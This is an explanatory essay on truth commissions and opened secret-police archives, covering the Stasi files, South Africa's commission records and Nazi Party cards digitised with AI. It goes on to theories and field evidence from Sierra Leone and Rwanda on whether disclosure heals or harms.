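# Opening historical archives with AI: evidence from truth commissions and secret police files

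## What truth commissions and opened archives are

Truth commissions and opened archives are two ways for a society to find out who did what to whom under a dictatorship, in a war or under racial rule. Both are part of transitional justice, the measures a society takes to deal with past mass abuse, such as trials, reparations and memorials.

Finding one person in such an archive used to be slow. For decades, anyone who wondered whether a grandfather had belonged to the Nazi Party had to send a formal request to Germany's Federal Archives or go through microfilm in Washington, according to *One Name at a Time*, a 2026 article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). People who asked to see their own file from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could wait up to six months for a first answer on whether one existed, according to *Access for Private Individuals*, guidance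 from the BStU, the agency that then kept the files. A search of the Nazi Party's membership cards now takes seconds because German newspapers used AI to read the scans, according to *Schluss mit Familienlegenden* (Arens, 2026), a report for the Catholic news agency KNA.

The old delay frustrated people, but it was also useful because someone had to care enough to ask for a file, and in the Stasi archive an official read it before the applicant did. Without that step, questions that archivists used to settle one request at a time come up for millions of names at once. Earlier disclosures are the best guide to what may follow, but most research on them concerns testimony and the screening of officials, and relatively little concerns documents released in bulk.

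### Five forms of disclosure

"Opening the files" can refer to at least five acts, which differ in who controls them.

| Form | What it is | Who chooses what comes out | Who is named | What explanation comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth commission | A temporary official body that investigates a pattern of past abuses and reports on it, usually without power to punish | The commissioners, within a legal mandate | Victims who testify; perpetrators, if the mandate and the evidence allow | A report, often in several volumes |
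| Lustration | Screening public officials for past work with a repressive regime, with exposure or exclusion from office as the result | Lawmakers, who list the posts, and the agency that checks the files | Holders of those posts and candidates for them | A finding about one person |
| File access | A legal right to read records that a former regime kept, often limited to one's own file | The applicant, then the archivist who prepares the file | The applicant, and informers where the law allows | Little beyond the file |
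| Official mass publication | A public institution opens a whole collection to everyone, usually online | The institution that holds the records | Everyone in the records, unless staff remove names first | Whatever the institution adds, which may be nothing |
| Leak | Someone with access passes records on without authority | The leaker, then whoever publishes | Anyone in the copied records | None, or a journalist's |

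Real cases are less tidy than the table. On paper, Tunisia's Truth and Dignity Commission, which finished its work in 2019, had the same search and seizure powers as the police. It received more than 62,000 complaints and mapped the archives of 213 institutions. But it never gained access to the archives of the President's office or the Interior Ministry, and its requests for the names of police officers involved in torture were unsuccessful. This account comes from Adel Maïzi, the commission's head of records, in *Archives and Human Rights* (2021), edited by Boel, Canavaggio and González Quintana. He is hardly a neutral witness, but commissions often depend on the cooperation of the ministries they investigate.

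Germany uses the same archive for lustration and file access. Public bodies may request Stasi records to check whether someone worked for the service, according to FIM-Portal, a German catalogue of administrative procedures. Private individuals may see what the Stasi collected about them, and more than two million people have done so since 1992, according to *Access to Stasi Records* by the Bundesarchiv (Federal Archives), which now holds the files. Researchers and journalists cannot ask for everything on a particular bishop, which the archive would treat as a fishing expedition. They can propose a study of how the Stasi worked in one village church, and if the files then reveal that the bishop informed, they may publish his name. Matthews (2017) gives this example in *How the Stasi archive handles potentially incriminating information*, a report for *Times Higher Education*.

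Mass publication skips all of this. In March 2026 the US National Archives put its microfilm of the Nazi Party's cards online, more than 5,000 reels, for anyone to browse without registering. *Were Grandma and Grandpa Nazis?* (2026), from Germany's international broadcaster DW, compares this with the German rules for the same cards, which require a written request, allow access only to relatives, and release nothing until 100 years after the person's birth or 10 years after their death. Guatemala and Paraguay had opened their police records just as fully long before. Kate Doyle of the National Security Archive, an American group that campaigns for open government, told Matthews that both countries chose complete openness on principle, but also lacked the staff to control access as the Stasi archive does.

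A leak can be as small as a hint. In the Stasi archive's early years, an archivist who came across something explosive might give a journalist one. A manager there told Matthews that this no longer happened, but Matthews also heard that it still does.

### South Africa's commission and its archive

South Africa's truth commission is the best known. Apartheid, the country's system of enforced racial segregation, ended with the elections of April 1994. Officials of the old regime wanted a blanket amnesty, and many radicals wanted trials like those at Nuremberg. Parliament compromised by allowing amnesty for politically motivated acts that perpetrators fully disclosed. The government appointed the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1995, with Archbishop Desmond Tutu as chair, and the hearings began in 1996.

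Most of the raw information came from statement takers, who went through questionnaires with people who came forward, rather than from the hearings the public remembers. Staff then condensed each account into a database with at least 60 fields, sorting the violence into five categories (killing, torture, severe ill treatment, abduction and "associated violation") and more than 63 types. *The Bitter Aloe Project*, an account of machine-learning work on these records funded partly by the University of Kentucky, gives an example of how much detail this process could remove. Selby Mavuso belonged to the armed wing of the African National Congress, the main liberation movement. South African soldiers abducted him in 1981, and members of a police unit later shot him and burned his body. His entry records these facts but omits that the police tortured him and tried to stop his heart by poisoning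 his beer.

Tutu handed the main report to President Nelson Mandela in 1998. The commission closed its Cape Town office in 2001, and the police and the military took its records to Pretoria by overnight train. The National Archives stored them, but the Department of Justice had inherited legal control, so both had to approve requests for anything sensitive. From 2010 the archivists could open everything except the records of the confidential "Section 29" hearings, requests for which still went through the department. A critical study of the country's archives alleged that both institutions had used the access-to-information law to block access. Graham Dominy, National Archivist until 2014, answers in the collection edited by Boel and colleagues that the law obliged them to weigh its exemptions. He is defending his own office, but the laws did overlap as he describes.

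Part of the database became public only after the South African History Archive, a non-governmental organisation, sued the Department of Justice and won a judgment in 2016. The release gives the names and ages of 21,399 victims, with a description of three or four sentences for each, but the department withheld the perpetrators' names. *The Bitter Aloe Project* used software to extract places and organisations from the descriptions, and found rural municipalities with unusually high rates of violence per head that had hardly figured in the hearings. The paper also warns that a map of the statements partly reflects who took part, because some victims never heard that statement takers were in the area, and others distrusted the commission or could not face telling their story. The same warning applies to almost any archive of testimony.

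The right to truth underlies disputes of this kind. It is the claim, recognised in UN documents, that victims and societies are entitled to know what happened and who was responsible. For a family, this claim can be concrete. A team in South Africa's prosecution service has searched since 2005 for people who disappeared under apartheid, using the commission's records along with police dockets, mortuary books and cemetery registers. By 2015 it had found 98 bodies. A whole society's claim is vaguer. Under Tunisia's 2013 law, preserving national memory is a right of every generation and a duty of the state. A family needs one file quickly, with the names left in, while a society may need the general pattern more than any single name. Neither claim obviously requires putting everybody's file online.

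### What is in the files, and why they mislead

The Stasi left at least 111 kilometres of documents, photographs, film reels and sound recordings, produced over 40 years in a country about a third the size of today's Germany. By one estimate, one East German in a hundred was an informant. The people who made these records were trying to control others, and that affected what they wrote down, so the files can't simply be treated as the hidden truth about East German society.

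An informer had a motive to make a report sound useful, and so did the officer who sent it up the chain. But Douglas Selvage, a historian at the Stasi archive, told Matthews that some people signed up as collaborators and never reported on anybody, while others went to the meetings and only said nice things. The novelist Christa Wolf reported on colleagues from 1959, but the Stasi had dropped her by 1962 and later spied on her for two decades. A reader who finds only the early file will misjudge her. The open records in Guatemala and Paraguay also include lies that the regimes made up to discredit their opponents.

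People whose names appear in secret police files often say that someone registered them without their knowledge. Given how these services worked, nobody can rule that out in advance, but it is also the most convenient explanation. The Nazi Party's membership cards provide a useful test of such claims. After researchers began going through the cards systematically in the 1990s, several eminent German scholars had to explain their membership, and many of those named said that a teacher or a Hitler Youth leader must have enrolled the whole group. Hollmann, writing on behalf of the Federal Archives in *Das Zeugnis der Quellen* (2026), reports that archival sources have not confirmed this in a single case. That settles the question fairly well for the Nazi Party's cards, but historians would have to do the same work again for the registers of secret police forces elsewhere.

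Opened archives also have gaps. The Nazi Party kept two card indexes, and the political scientist Jürgen Falter estimates that 44% of the central index and 77% of the regional one survived. Since many members had a card in both, GIJN estimates that together they cover about 90% of memberships. This is roughly consistent with Falter's figures: if everyone had two cards and the losses were independent, 0.56 × 0.23, or 13%, would be missing from both. A missing card is therefore weak evidence that someone stayed out of the party.

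Losses are worse when people with something to hide choose which records to destroy. In July 1993, less than a year before South Africa's first democratic elections, the state's Security Secretariat told every government department to destroy the classified records it had received from elsewhere. Truckloads reportedly went into the furnaces of a state steelworks. The records that survive from that period survive partly by luck. One regional office, for example, had missed the circular and asked the archives what to do. An archivist had the office's records moved to safety at once, and the commission later drew crucial evidence from them.

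Opening one archive but not another also distorts the picture of who was responsible. Selvage argues that East Germany's ruling party used the Stasi as a scapegoat after 1989. Stasi informers became notorious, while most party officials did not. The party itself could keep people under suspicion, or their families, out of university or a profession, but its records on individual cases can stay closed because they contain personal data or because nobody has paid to process them.

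### How researchers measure the effects

Advocates of disclosure usually say it will bring reconciliation, more trust and less violence. Each of these terms can mean several things, and studies sometimes seem to disagree only because they measured different ones.

In this literature, reconciliation means that people from opposing sides come to accept each other as neighbours and fellow citizens. Researchers mostly measure it with surveys that ask whether respondents have forgiven those who harmed them, what they think of the other group, and whether they would let its members hold a rally. Some studies look instead at behaviour, such as friendships across the old divide or contributions to a shared village project. Behaviour is harder to fake than survey answers, because people who have just attended a reconciliation programme may know what they are supposed to say.

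Trust can mean trust in other people or trust in institutions such as courts, police and parliament. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, someone who learns from a file that a friend informed on them may trust friends less but have more trust in the archive that provided the file. Researchers again rely mostly on surveys, and a result for one kind of trust should not be taken as a result for the other.

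To measure violence, researchers who compare countries count deaths in political conflict, check whether a civil war has restarted, or use indexes that score governments on killings, torture and disappearances. A known weakness of these indexes is that they rely on reports of abuse, so a country that has become more open may score worse only because the scorers learn about more of its abuses. After a leak or a published list, the relevant measure is how many of the people named came to harm, a much smaller number that national statistics would probably miss.

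Mental health became a fourth outcome because some studies found that people who took part in truth-telling felt worse afterwards, even where relations in the community improved. It had been part of the original promise only in the loose sense that truth was supposed to heal. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires on symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. These record distress at the time of the survey, weeks or years later, but cannot show how a person would have fared after a lifetime of not knowing.

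### Timing, context and redaction

Whoever holds the records has three decisions to make, whatever the form of disclosure.

The first question is when to release the records and who should see them first. The United States offered the Nazi Party's membership cards to West Germany as early as 1967, and the Germans did not take them until 1994. The historian Johannes Spohr told DW that this was because too many former members still held influential positions. The delay protected those people from their neighbours' questions, but it also meant that many relatives could no longer ask them anything. Archives can choose something between secrecy and full publication, such as letting the people affected see the records before everyone else.

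Context is the explanation released with a record. A membership card lists a name, a date of birth and a date of joining. It does not show whether the member was a fanatic or an opportunist, and the Federal Archives found that people who received a copy of a card usually had more questions than before. A commission's report routinely includes an explanation, but when records are published in bulk, somebody has to decide to write one.

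Redaction, which means removing or covering parts of a record before its release, takes most of the labour. In 2017 the Stasi archive employed nearly 500 officials to find, read and redact files. When the memorial at a former Stasi prison in Berlin opened in 1994 and asked for a list of the prisoners, it received files with every name blacked out, which its director called useless. Later, preparing the records of one patient at the prison hospital could take six months, and there had been about 3,000 patients. Archives also differ on which names to cover. Germany's rules protect victims and let researchers expose informers, whereas South Africa's 2016 release included victims' names and removed those of perpetrators.

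## Why disclosure might heal or harm

Whether an archive should publish or redact a name depends largely on what people do after they read it. Supporters and opponents of disclosure both have theories about this. Each theory is a sequence of causes and effects that fails if any step fails, so we can say in advance what evidence would count against it.

More than one of these theories can be true at once. The same list of names could restore one family's standing and get a neighbor beaten up. Jon Elster, a political theorist, remarks in a chapter of *Law in Peace Negotiations* (2010), edited by Bergsmo and Kalmanovitz, that people dislike trade-offs and tend to assume all good things go together.

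### How disclosure might heal

Many victims of dictatorships were harmed first by the violence and then by officials who denied it. If a public body confirms what happened, neighbours and officials can no longer treat the victim as a liar or a criminal. The victim regains the standing of an ordinary citizen and, according to the theory, finds it easier to live alongside people from the other side. By confirming facts, the truth commissions in South Africa and Chile also laid the groundwork for reparations.

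Elster doubts the last step. A victim who learns who the offender was and then watches him go free may well feel bitter rather than healed. Elster suggests it might be better not to know offenders' names when they have immunity, though he thought the evidence was still unsettled. If he is right, victims whose accounts the state has confirmed should be no more willing to live with former enemies than similar victims still waiting for confirmation.

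Acknowledgement also has to come from someone. Chile combined disclosure with a public apology, according to *Speaking Truth to Reconciliation*, an essay in the journal *Humanity*. A scanned page on a website comes with no apology and no listener, so good results among people who testified would be weak evidence of how people are affected by finding their own names in an online search.

A second theory concerns disclosure's effect on everyone else. The writer and politician Michael Ignatieff argued that truth-telling "narrows the space of acceptable lies", as quoted in *Seeking the truth*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP. He told a Harvard forum that "impermissible lies" keep societies from healing after extreme conflict, according to the Belfer Center's *The Truth about Truth Commissions*. This claim is fairly modest, since people can still disagree about causes and blame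 but can no longer deny in public that the killings took place.

Elster considers making past crimes harder to deny perhaps the most important effect of truth commissions. Many white South Africans might have refused to believe in the crimes of apartheid if the hearings had not documented them so fully. In Argentina and Chile, the commissions made it impossible to maintain that the dictatorships had merely weeded out criminal subversives. Linfield, in an essay for *Boston Review*, writes that truth matters especially in a society founded on a lie, as apartheid South Africa was on the supposed superiority of whites.

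Surveys could refute this theory by finding as much denial after a report as before it. The theory is also less convincing for documents released in bulk than for a commission's report, because secret police files contain fabrications that a reader looking for a lie can find. Elster points out that transitional justice needs knowledge, which requires proof as well as truth. Publishing the names of suspects without documents, or without giving the suspects a chance to answer, does not meet that standard.

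The third theory is that disclosure prevents blackmail. Suppose a member of parliament once informed for the secret police, and a former officer has the file. The officer can threaten to release it unless the politician votes a certain way. Once the public knows about the file, the threat is worthless and the politician can listen to voters again. Ang and Nalepa (2019) make this case for lustration in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?* and test it on 84 countries that became democracies after 1946. They find that the benefit depends on how severe the law is and how much the politicians would suffer from exposure, and that the potential for blackmail rises as the politicians and the old elite get closer in ideology, presumably because politicians give in more readily when the concession is small.

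The argument would be weaker if politicians in countries that exposed collaborators followed their voters' wishes no more closely than politicians elsewhere. The argument also applies only to people in public office. Mass publication may not end the blackmail of private citizens, because the first person to find a name among millions of unread pages can still threaten to expose it.

### How disclosure might harm

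The simplest fear is that publishing names will lead to revenge by giving angry people a target. Elster cites an Argentine navy captain, well known for his brutality, who suffered dozens of attacks from strangers and from people who said he had tortured them or their relatives. But when the Archdiocese of São Paulo published a list of 444 torturers in 1985, the people named reportedly faced little beyond contempt, though Elster thinks contempt can hurt as much as a legal penalty. Two cases can't show how common attacks are. Researchers would have to follow everyone on a list and compare them with similar people whose names stayed secret. If the named people came to no more harm, the theory would fail. Elster also objects that punishment belongs to courts, not to victims or bystanders, regardless of how common attacks are.

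Retraumatisation means that telling or reading about an atrocity brings back the distress of the original event. Recall can also be part of treatment. Therapists treat post-traumatic stress by having patients recall the event repeatedly, in a controlled setting, until the memory becomes less distressing. A hearing may give people the recall without the treatment. If so, symptoms should rise among people who take part, compared with similar people who do not, and should still be higher months later. Researchers have measured this for testimony. An online archive may be riskier in one respect, because nobody knows who is reading the scans, whereas a commission knows who is testifying and can have a counsellor in the room.

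Disclosure can also set groups against each other. When most of the accused come from one party or community, its other members may take the findings as an attack on all of them, defend the accused and distrust the archive. *Polarisation*, a paper by Slye and Brankovic (2025) for the Institute for Integrated Transitions, calls the relationship between transitional justice and polarisation underexamined and too risky to ignore. The theory that disclosure causes backlash holds only if attitudes on the accused side harden after a release.

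Gökarıksel, who has studied lustration in Poland, doubts that naming individuals helps here, even though it moves the blame from a group to particular people. He describes lustration as a "moral autopsy" that treats communism as a dead and criminal past and looks for the truth about it in the people linked to it, above all those linked to the secret service. On this view, a few thousand informers come to represent a whole system, much as the Stasi did in East Germany.

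The last fear is that disclosure will damage trust between people who know each other. Someone who learns that a friend was an informer may start to distrust neighbours and relatives, and then perhaps people in general. This would matter for politics as well as private life, because democracy relies on trust and reciprocity, while a society of mutually suspicious groups is no great problem for a dictatorship, as Monika Nalepa writes in a passage quoted on New Books Network's *Monika Nalepa on Transitional Justice in Post-Communist Europe*.

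Keeping files closed also breeds suspicion. In January 1990 a Hungarian secret police officer revealed that the service was still spying on the opposition. After the elections that spring, every member of parliament was under suspicion, and two of them proposed a lustration law partly to end the rumours. Disclosure should therefore lower trust among people who had thought well of their friends, and might raise it among people who had suspected everyone. Surveys that measured only average trust could miss both effects. Researchers have also documented that some former East Germans would rather not find out what the files contain.

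### Nalepa's theory of the skeletons in the closet

Politicians have their own reasons, separate from society's, for wanting files open or shut. *Skeletons in the Closet* (Nalepa, 2010) gives the best-known account of them. Nalepa asks why communist rulers in Eastern Europe gave up power peacefully in 1989. In several countries they offered free elections in exchange for amnesty, which mostly meant a promise that the new government would not expose collaborators. Nobody could enforce that promise once the rulers had left office.

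Nalepa's chapter in the volume edited by Bergsmo and Kalmanovitz models the problem as a small game. If the rulers stay in power, both sides get 0. If the rulers step down and the opposition keeps its promise, both get 1. If the opposition breaks the promise, it gets 2 and the rulers get −1. The opposition does better by breaking its promise once in power, and the rulers expect this, so they stay, even though both sides would have preferred the bargain. Yet in Poland and Hungary the rulers did negotiate, and the new governments kept their promise for years.

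To explain this, she borrows a story from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that she will identify him to the police. The victim can make her promise of silence believable by committing a crime and giving him the evidence. In Eastern Europe, the secret police files were that evidence. The police had recruited informers inside the opposition, and the informers hid this from their fellow dissidents. The outgoing rulers knew roughly how many informers there were, while the opposition could only guess. A party that opened the files to hurt the communists might find its own leaders in them.

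According to *Infiltration as insurance* (Nalepa, 2007), the insurance works only if the new government suspects that some of its people are compromised but does not know how badly, and the old side can still expose them. Nalepa adds that a government that knows the names but cannot remove those people is in much the same position as one that does not know.

The rulers' willingness to negotiate suggests to the incoming side how heavily it has been infiltrated. Nalepa gives a numerical version, written to explain why Colombian paramilitaries were disarming, in which infiltration has four equally likely levels from 0 to 3. Breaking the promise is worth 4 minus the level to the incoming side, and keeping it is worth 2. If the incoming side knew nothing more, it would break the promise, because breaking is worth 2.5 on average. But in the equilibrium she describes, the outgoing side refuses to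 deal when the level is 0, because it would have no protection. An offer therefore rules out level 0, and the average value of breaking the promise falls to 2, the same as keeping it. The incoming side is then indifferent, and sometimes keeps the promise and sometimes breaks it.

That fits Eastern Europe, where Poland and Hungary waited while the Czechs and East Germans exposed collaborators quickly. But a model that allows both outcomes gets little support from either. A better test is whether the parties that believed they were infiltrated were the ones that opposed lustration.

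In 2004 Nalepa interviewed 51 members of the political elite in Poland and 26 in Hungary, and much of what they told her supports this. Hungary's last communist prime minister, Miklós Németh, gave his successor, József Antall, a list of collaborators in the opposition parties. Most of her Hungarian respondents suggested that Antall's party was the most infiltrated. His coalition voted down the first lustration bill, and one of the party's former members of parliament reportedly admitted that the law would have cost the government its majority. In Poland, the dissident Adam Michnik spent a couple of months in 1990 going through the secret police archives with two historians, and afterwards firmly opposed opening them.

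Much of this is rumour and recollection, and some of it has other explanations. Michnik never said what he found. He may have been worried about informers among his friends, or convinced that the files were unfit to judge anyone by. Polish opponents of lustration argued at the time that much of the evidence was gone and that the rest could be fake. A deputy defence minister also warned that the army would lose about 7,000 officers under one screening plan. The Hungarian evidence is stronger because a party there had a list and then voted as the theory predicts.

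### What happens when a party can search first

A much simplified version of the model shows how the bargain depends on a party not knowing whether it was infiltrated. Suppose that a party gains 2 from opening the files, because this embarrasses its rivals, but loses 10 if its own people turn out to be informers. Let *p* be the party's estimate of the chance that it is infiltrated. Opening the files is then worth 2 − 10*p* on average, and keeping the promise is worth 0, so the party keeps its promise when *p* is above 0.2. Even a party that thinks infiltration is unlikely may keep its promise, because the possible loss is much larger than the gain.

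In Nalepa's model, the party must decide whether to open the files without knowing if there are informers in its own ranks. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the simplified version, and Nalepa does not claim it. Suppose the party can search a copy of the archive cheaply and in private before it decides. If it finds informers in its ranks, it keeps the files shut. If it finds none, it opens them and gets its payoff of 2.

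| Party's estimate of *p* | Average value of opening the files | Decision without a search | Chance that it breaks the promise after a perfect search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Breaks the promise | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Keeps the promise | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 2 − 6 = −4 | Keeps the promise | 0.4 |

In the middle row, a promise that was safe becomes one the party will probably break. The search does not have to be perfect either. If it catches four out of five infiltrated parties, a party that started with an estimate of 0.3 and found nothing would lower it to about 0.08, well under the threshold. The search would have to miss more than 58% of infiltrated parties before a clean result no longer brought the estimate below the threshold.

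In Nalepa's model, outgoing rulers know how infiltrated the opposition is, so if they expect a search of the files, they also know whether the promise will hold. They would then have no reason to step down for an opposition with no informers, so the least infiltrated movements would find it hardest to negotiate. The rulers might also burn the files before leaving. These problems apply to future transitions, since the bargains of 1989 are long over, and they matter only if the new party can get the records.

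Something similar has already happened without computers. Michnik spent months in the archive and Antall had a list, and both then opposed disclosure, as the simplified version predicts for people who have found bad news. But only a few people saw those records. With a searchable copy, every party could check for itself, and those that found nothing damaging about themselves would press to open the archive.

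### The case for forgetting

For much of European history, peace came with an agreement to forget. The Athenian democrats gave the defeated oligarchs an amnesty in 403 BC but made them leave the city. The treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 promised "perpetual oblivion" for everything the parties had done to each other. Kant thought amnesty was part of the idea of making peace.

Spain is the usual modern example of choosing silence about the past. After the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, the main parties broadly agreed not to use the civil war and the dictatorship against one another, an understanding Spaniards call the pact of forgetting. An amnesty law of 1977 covered the regime's officials as well as its opponents. *Speaking Truth to Reconciliation* groups Spain with Poland as countries that drew a "thick line" under the past in the hope that everyone could start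 again. Spanish democracy survived, but that does not show that silence was the reason. Argentina put its generals on trial in the 1980s and has also stayed a democracy.

In his 2016 book *In Praise of Forgetting*, David Rieff, a writer who has reported on wars, questions whether remembering has ever stopped people from repeating past crimes, and argues that reopening old wounds neither remedies injustice nor reconciles anyone, according to the Belfast International Arts Festival's *Historical Memory and its Ironies*. Murray (2016), in a review of the book, summarises its concern that a supposed duty to remember may even make violence worse or get in the way of justice. If Rieff is right, violence or hostility should tend to rise when a country breaks a long silence, and countries that never kept silent should do worse than comparable ones that did.

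In an interview with WNYC Studios, *In Praise of Forgetting*, Rieff distinguishes history, which is about the past, from memory, which is about how people use the past for present purposes. He objects mainly to memory, so his argument is narrower than it sounds. Bulk publication lets a woman read her own file to find out who reported her, which is closer to history, but it also lets a party publish its rivals' files a week before an election, which is what he warns against.

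One objection to silence is that it protects perpetrators. Poland's first non-communist government left most army and security officers in their posts and even promoted some. Silence also makes it easier to deny that anything happened. Elster suggests that without public recognition of the truth, some of the old repressive regimes might have come back.

Even under a pact of silence, people with access to the files can still use them. According to a popular rumour in Hungary, Antall used files on two of his coalition partners to secure their support. The press reported that he selectively released dossiers to damage the former communists before the 1994 elections. When his party was about to lose both the elections and its exclusive access to the files, it dropped its opposition to lustration and passed a harsh law covering some 12,000 people, which the Constitutional Court struck down in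 December 1994. Nalepa explains the party's reversal partly by Antall's wish to deny his successor the same private access. In Poland and the Czech Republic, lists of alleged informers later reached the internet anyway.

Someone who wanted a society to forget would have to destroy the records. That would end blackmail and leaks, but it would also destroy the evidence victims need to claim reparations and families need to find their dead.

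## Experiments and local studies of truth-telling

Nobody can see how a country that opened up its past would have fared if it had kept quiet, or the reverse. Villages are easier to study because researchers can pair similar ones and randomly choose which of the two holds a truth-telling ceremony. If a difference later appears across many pairs, the ceremony probably caused it. Researchers have done this on a large scale in Sierra Leone. Studies in Rwanda, Chile, Norway and South Africa use other methods to identify cause and effect, some of them much weaker.

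### Village forums in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002 and killed more than 50,000 people. Much of the violence was between neighbours. A national truth commission later heard over 7,000 statements, but it reached few people in the countryside. In 2007 a local group called Fambul Tok ("family talk" in Krio) began holding forums in the villages. Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016), in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*, found that the forums repaired social ties but harmed people's mental health. Their working paper, *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (2015), describes the design and results at length.

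Fambul Tok works with clusters of about ten villages, known as sections, and first asks the chiefs for consent. Over several months it trains a committee of local leaders, war survivors and former fighters in mediation and trauma healing, and the committee invites victims and perpetrators to take part. The forum is a two-day bonfire ceremony. Victims describe what happened to them, perpetrators ask for forgiveness, and everyone joins in prayers, dancing and a cleansing ritual. Nobody receives money or faces punishment. Afterwards the group sets up a "peace tree" for settling disputes, a women's group and, in some places, a shared farm.

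The researchers paired 100 sections that were willing to take part, matching them on wartime violence, economic activity and psychological health, and randomly chose one section in each pair to receive the programme. Interviewers with no role in the forums surveyed 2,383 people in 200 villages, two in each section, according to *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. They returned to the first 40 sections 9 and 31 months after the ceremonies, and to the other 60 after about a year and a half. About 40% of respondents said they had attended a ceremony, so the results also cover people who only heard about it from others.

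Forgiveness rose among people hurt in the war, who made up more than 80% of the sample. At the outset, victims who had lost a relative to the violence were less forgiving than other victims, and the effect of the forums was about 30% as large as that gap. Trust in former fighters rose by 9% in the working paper and by 22% in J-PAL's summary. Only people who knew a former fighter answered the question about trust in them, which may be why the two estimates differ so much. Villagers did not become more trusting of people in general. They held the fighters just as responsible as before, and they were no more confident that people would stay out of another war.

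The table gives some of the other differences between villages with and without a forum.

| Outcome | Villages without a forum | Difference in villages with one |
|---|---|---|
| Times other respondents named a person as a good friend | 2.12 | +0.23 |
| Times other respondents named a person as someone to ask for help | 3.25 | +0.36 |
| Belongs to a parent-teacher association | 13.7% | +3.4 points |
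| Contributed to a parent-teacher association | 6.6% | +2.3 points |
| Contributed to public facilities such as wells and clinics | 39.7% | +2.9 points |
| Has symptoms that suggest post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 8.0% | +2.9 points |

The results for friendships and group membership are fairly solid, but those for public goods are weaker. The combined index for public goods narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the figure for wells and clinics missed it by more.

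Depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress all got worse, and the combined mental health index fell by about 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). That is a small shift for the average villager, but the last row of the table means that roughly three more people in every hundred had symptoms suggesting PTSD. J-PAL also says that depression became 47% more common and anxiety 37% more common, but this looks like a misreading. In the working paper, those percentages compare the effect of the forums with the effect of having been maimed in the war, and the figure for post-traumatic stress is 28%.

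In the sections that the interviewers visited twice, the harm to mental health was as large after 31 months as after 9, and forgiveness had lasted too. But an early rise in general trust had disappeared by the second visit.

Cilliers and colleagues argue that people can get along better and still feel worse because forgiving someone and recovering from what he did are separate processes. A woman may hear a man confess, forgive him and start greeting him at the market again, but the memory of the attack, which she had managed to push away, may now return every night. A public admission can also improve relations for villagers who never testified, because it ends the pretence that nothing happened. They suggest that the distress comes from a short, intense exposure to bad memories that leaves no time to get used to them. Critics of truth commissions had feared this retraumatisation.

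The evidence that truth-telling itself caused the forums' effects is indirect but decent. An aid programme in Sierra Leone held regular village meetings over roughly the same period and spent $100 per household, but did not increase participation in community groups. The forums also had no effect on everyday quarrels over land and loans, which they might have reduced if simply bringing people together were enough. Still, villages received a package that included months of organising and a women's group, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of each part. It also did not test the longer counselling after the ceremony that the researchers propose as a remedy.

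### Rwanda's gacaca courts

Rwanda's gacaca courts dealt with the genocide of 1994, in which, by common estimates, close to a million people died. A decade later, about 130,000 suspects were still in prison, and the government adapted a traditional form of village justice to try them. Elected local judges heard each case where the crime had allegedly taken place. Survivors and neighbours testified in front of the accused, who could get a shorter sentence by confessing. Unlike truth commissions, these courts could punish people, but they too asked victims to speak in public about what they had suffered.

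In 2006 Karen Brounéus, a peace researcher, surveyed a random sample of 1,200 Rwandan adults for her dissertation, *Rethinking Reconciliation*. People who had testified in a gacaca had more depression and PTSD than people who had not. According to a report on the trade website MedicalSearch, 36% of witnesses had PTSD, compared with 19% of others, and witnesses' risk of depression was more than 50% higher.

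The people with the most terrible things to testify about were probably in a worse state before they entered the court, which could explain the gap. Brounéus adjusted for gender and for how much trauma people had experienced, and the gap remained. But a questionnaire can only partly capture what someone lived through in 1994, and a one-time survey cannot show who was already ill. Her study is good evidence that witnesses needed help, but weaker evidence that testifying was the reason.

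Rimé, Kanyangara and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of Gacaca tribunals in Rwanda*, come closer to an answer because they questioned people before and after a trial. Their 755 volunteers were survivors and prisoners accused of taking part in the genocide. About half went through a gacaca trial between the two interviews. The rest came from areas where the courts would not start for another year.

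The survivors' average score for post-traumatic symptoms, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.4 before the trial to 3.3 after it, while the comparison group's score did not change. The score for prisoners who took part fell slightly, from 2.4 to 2.1. Each side also came to think better of the other. Survivors' agreement with positive descriptions of the prisoners, such as "sincere" or "generous", rose from 2.2 to 4.0 on a nine-point scale, and both sides became less inclined to see the other as all alike. Survivors felt less shame after the trial, while prisoners felt more. *Trust, Individual Guilt, Collective Guilt and Dispositions Toward Reconciliation Among Rwandan Survivors*, by Kanyangara, Rimé and colleagues, reports a similar shift in guilt, but apparently among the same people, so it adds detail rather than independent support.

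Rwanda shows the same split as Sierra Leone, but the psychological harm was less evenly spread. In Sierra Leone, where nobody was waiting for a verdict, the effects did not differ between former fighters and everyone else. In Rwanda, survivors and accused prisoners both came out of the trials sadder, more fearful and more anxious, but post-traumatic symptoms rose among the survivors and eased among the accused. Rimé and colleagues suggest that the trials ended years of uncertainty for the prisoners and offered them a way back into the community.

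The Rwandan effects are large enough to warrant some caution. The survivors' symptoms rose by nearly two standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in Sierra Leone. Part of the gap arises because the Rwandan study covered only participants, who were interviewed within weeks, while the trial was fresh. But survivors who were about to attend a trial were already much sadder than the comparison group, and local officials were present when the interviewers recruited survivors. Because the government was promoting the courts, some people may have known which answers about reconciliation were welcome. That would inflate the social gains, though it would hardly explain why survivors reported more nightmares.

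Witnesses had little support. GSDRC's *Truth telling as talking cure*, a summary of earlier work by Brounéus, notes that the courts did not offer a safe, controlled setting for treatment and that the stigma of sexual violence may make testifying riskier for women. However, Ibuka, Kanyarwanda, DED/ZFD's *gacaca et trauma* (2007) describes a project that gave traumatised victims psychological and social support during the trials.

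### Museums and curated documents

Visitors to Chile's Museum of Memory and Human Rights see press reports, recordings, film and videotaped accounts of torture from the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet, which ruled from 1973 to 1990. Nobody testifies in person, so a visit is more like looking through an archive than attending a forum, but curators have chosen every item and arranged them into a story that ends with the return of democracy.

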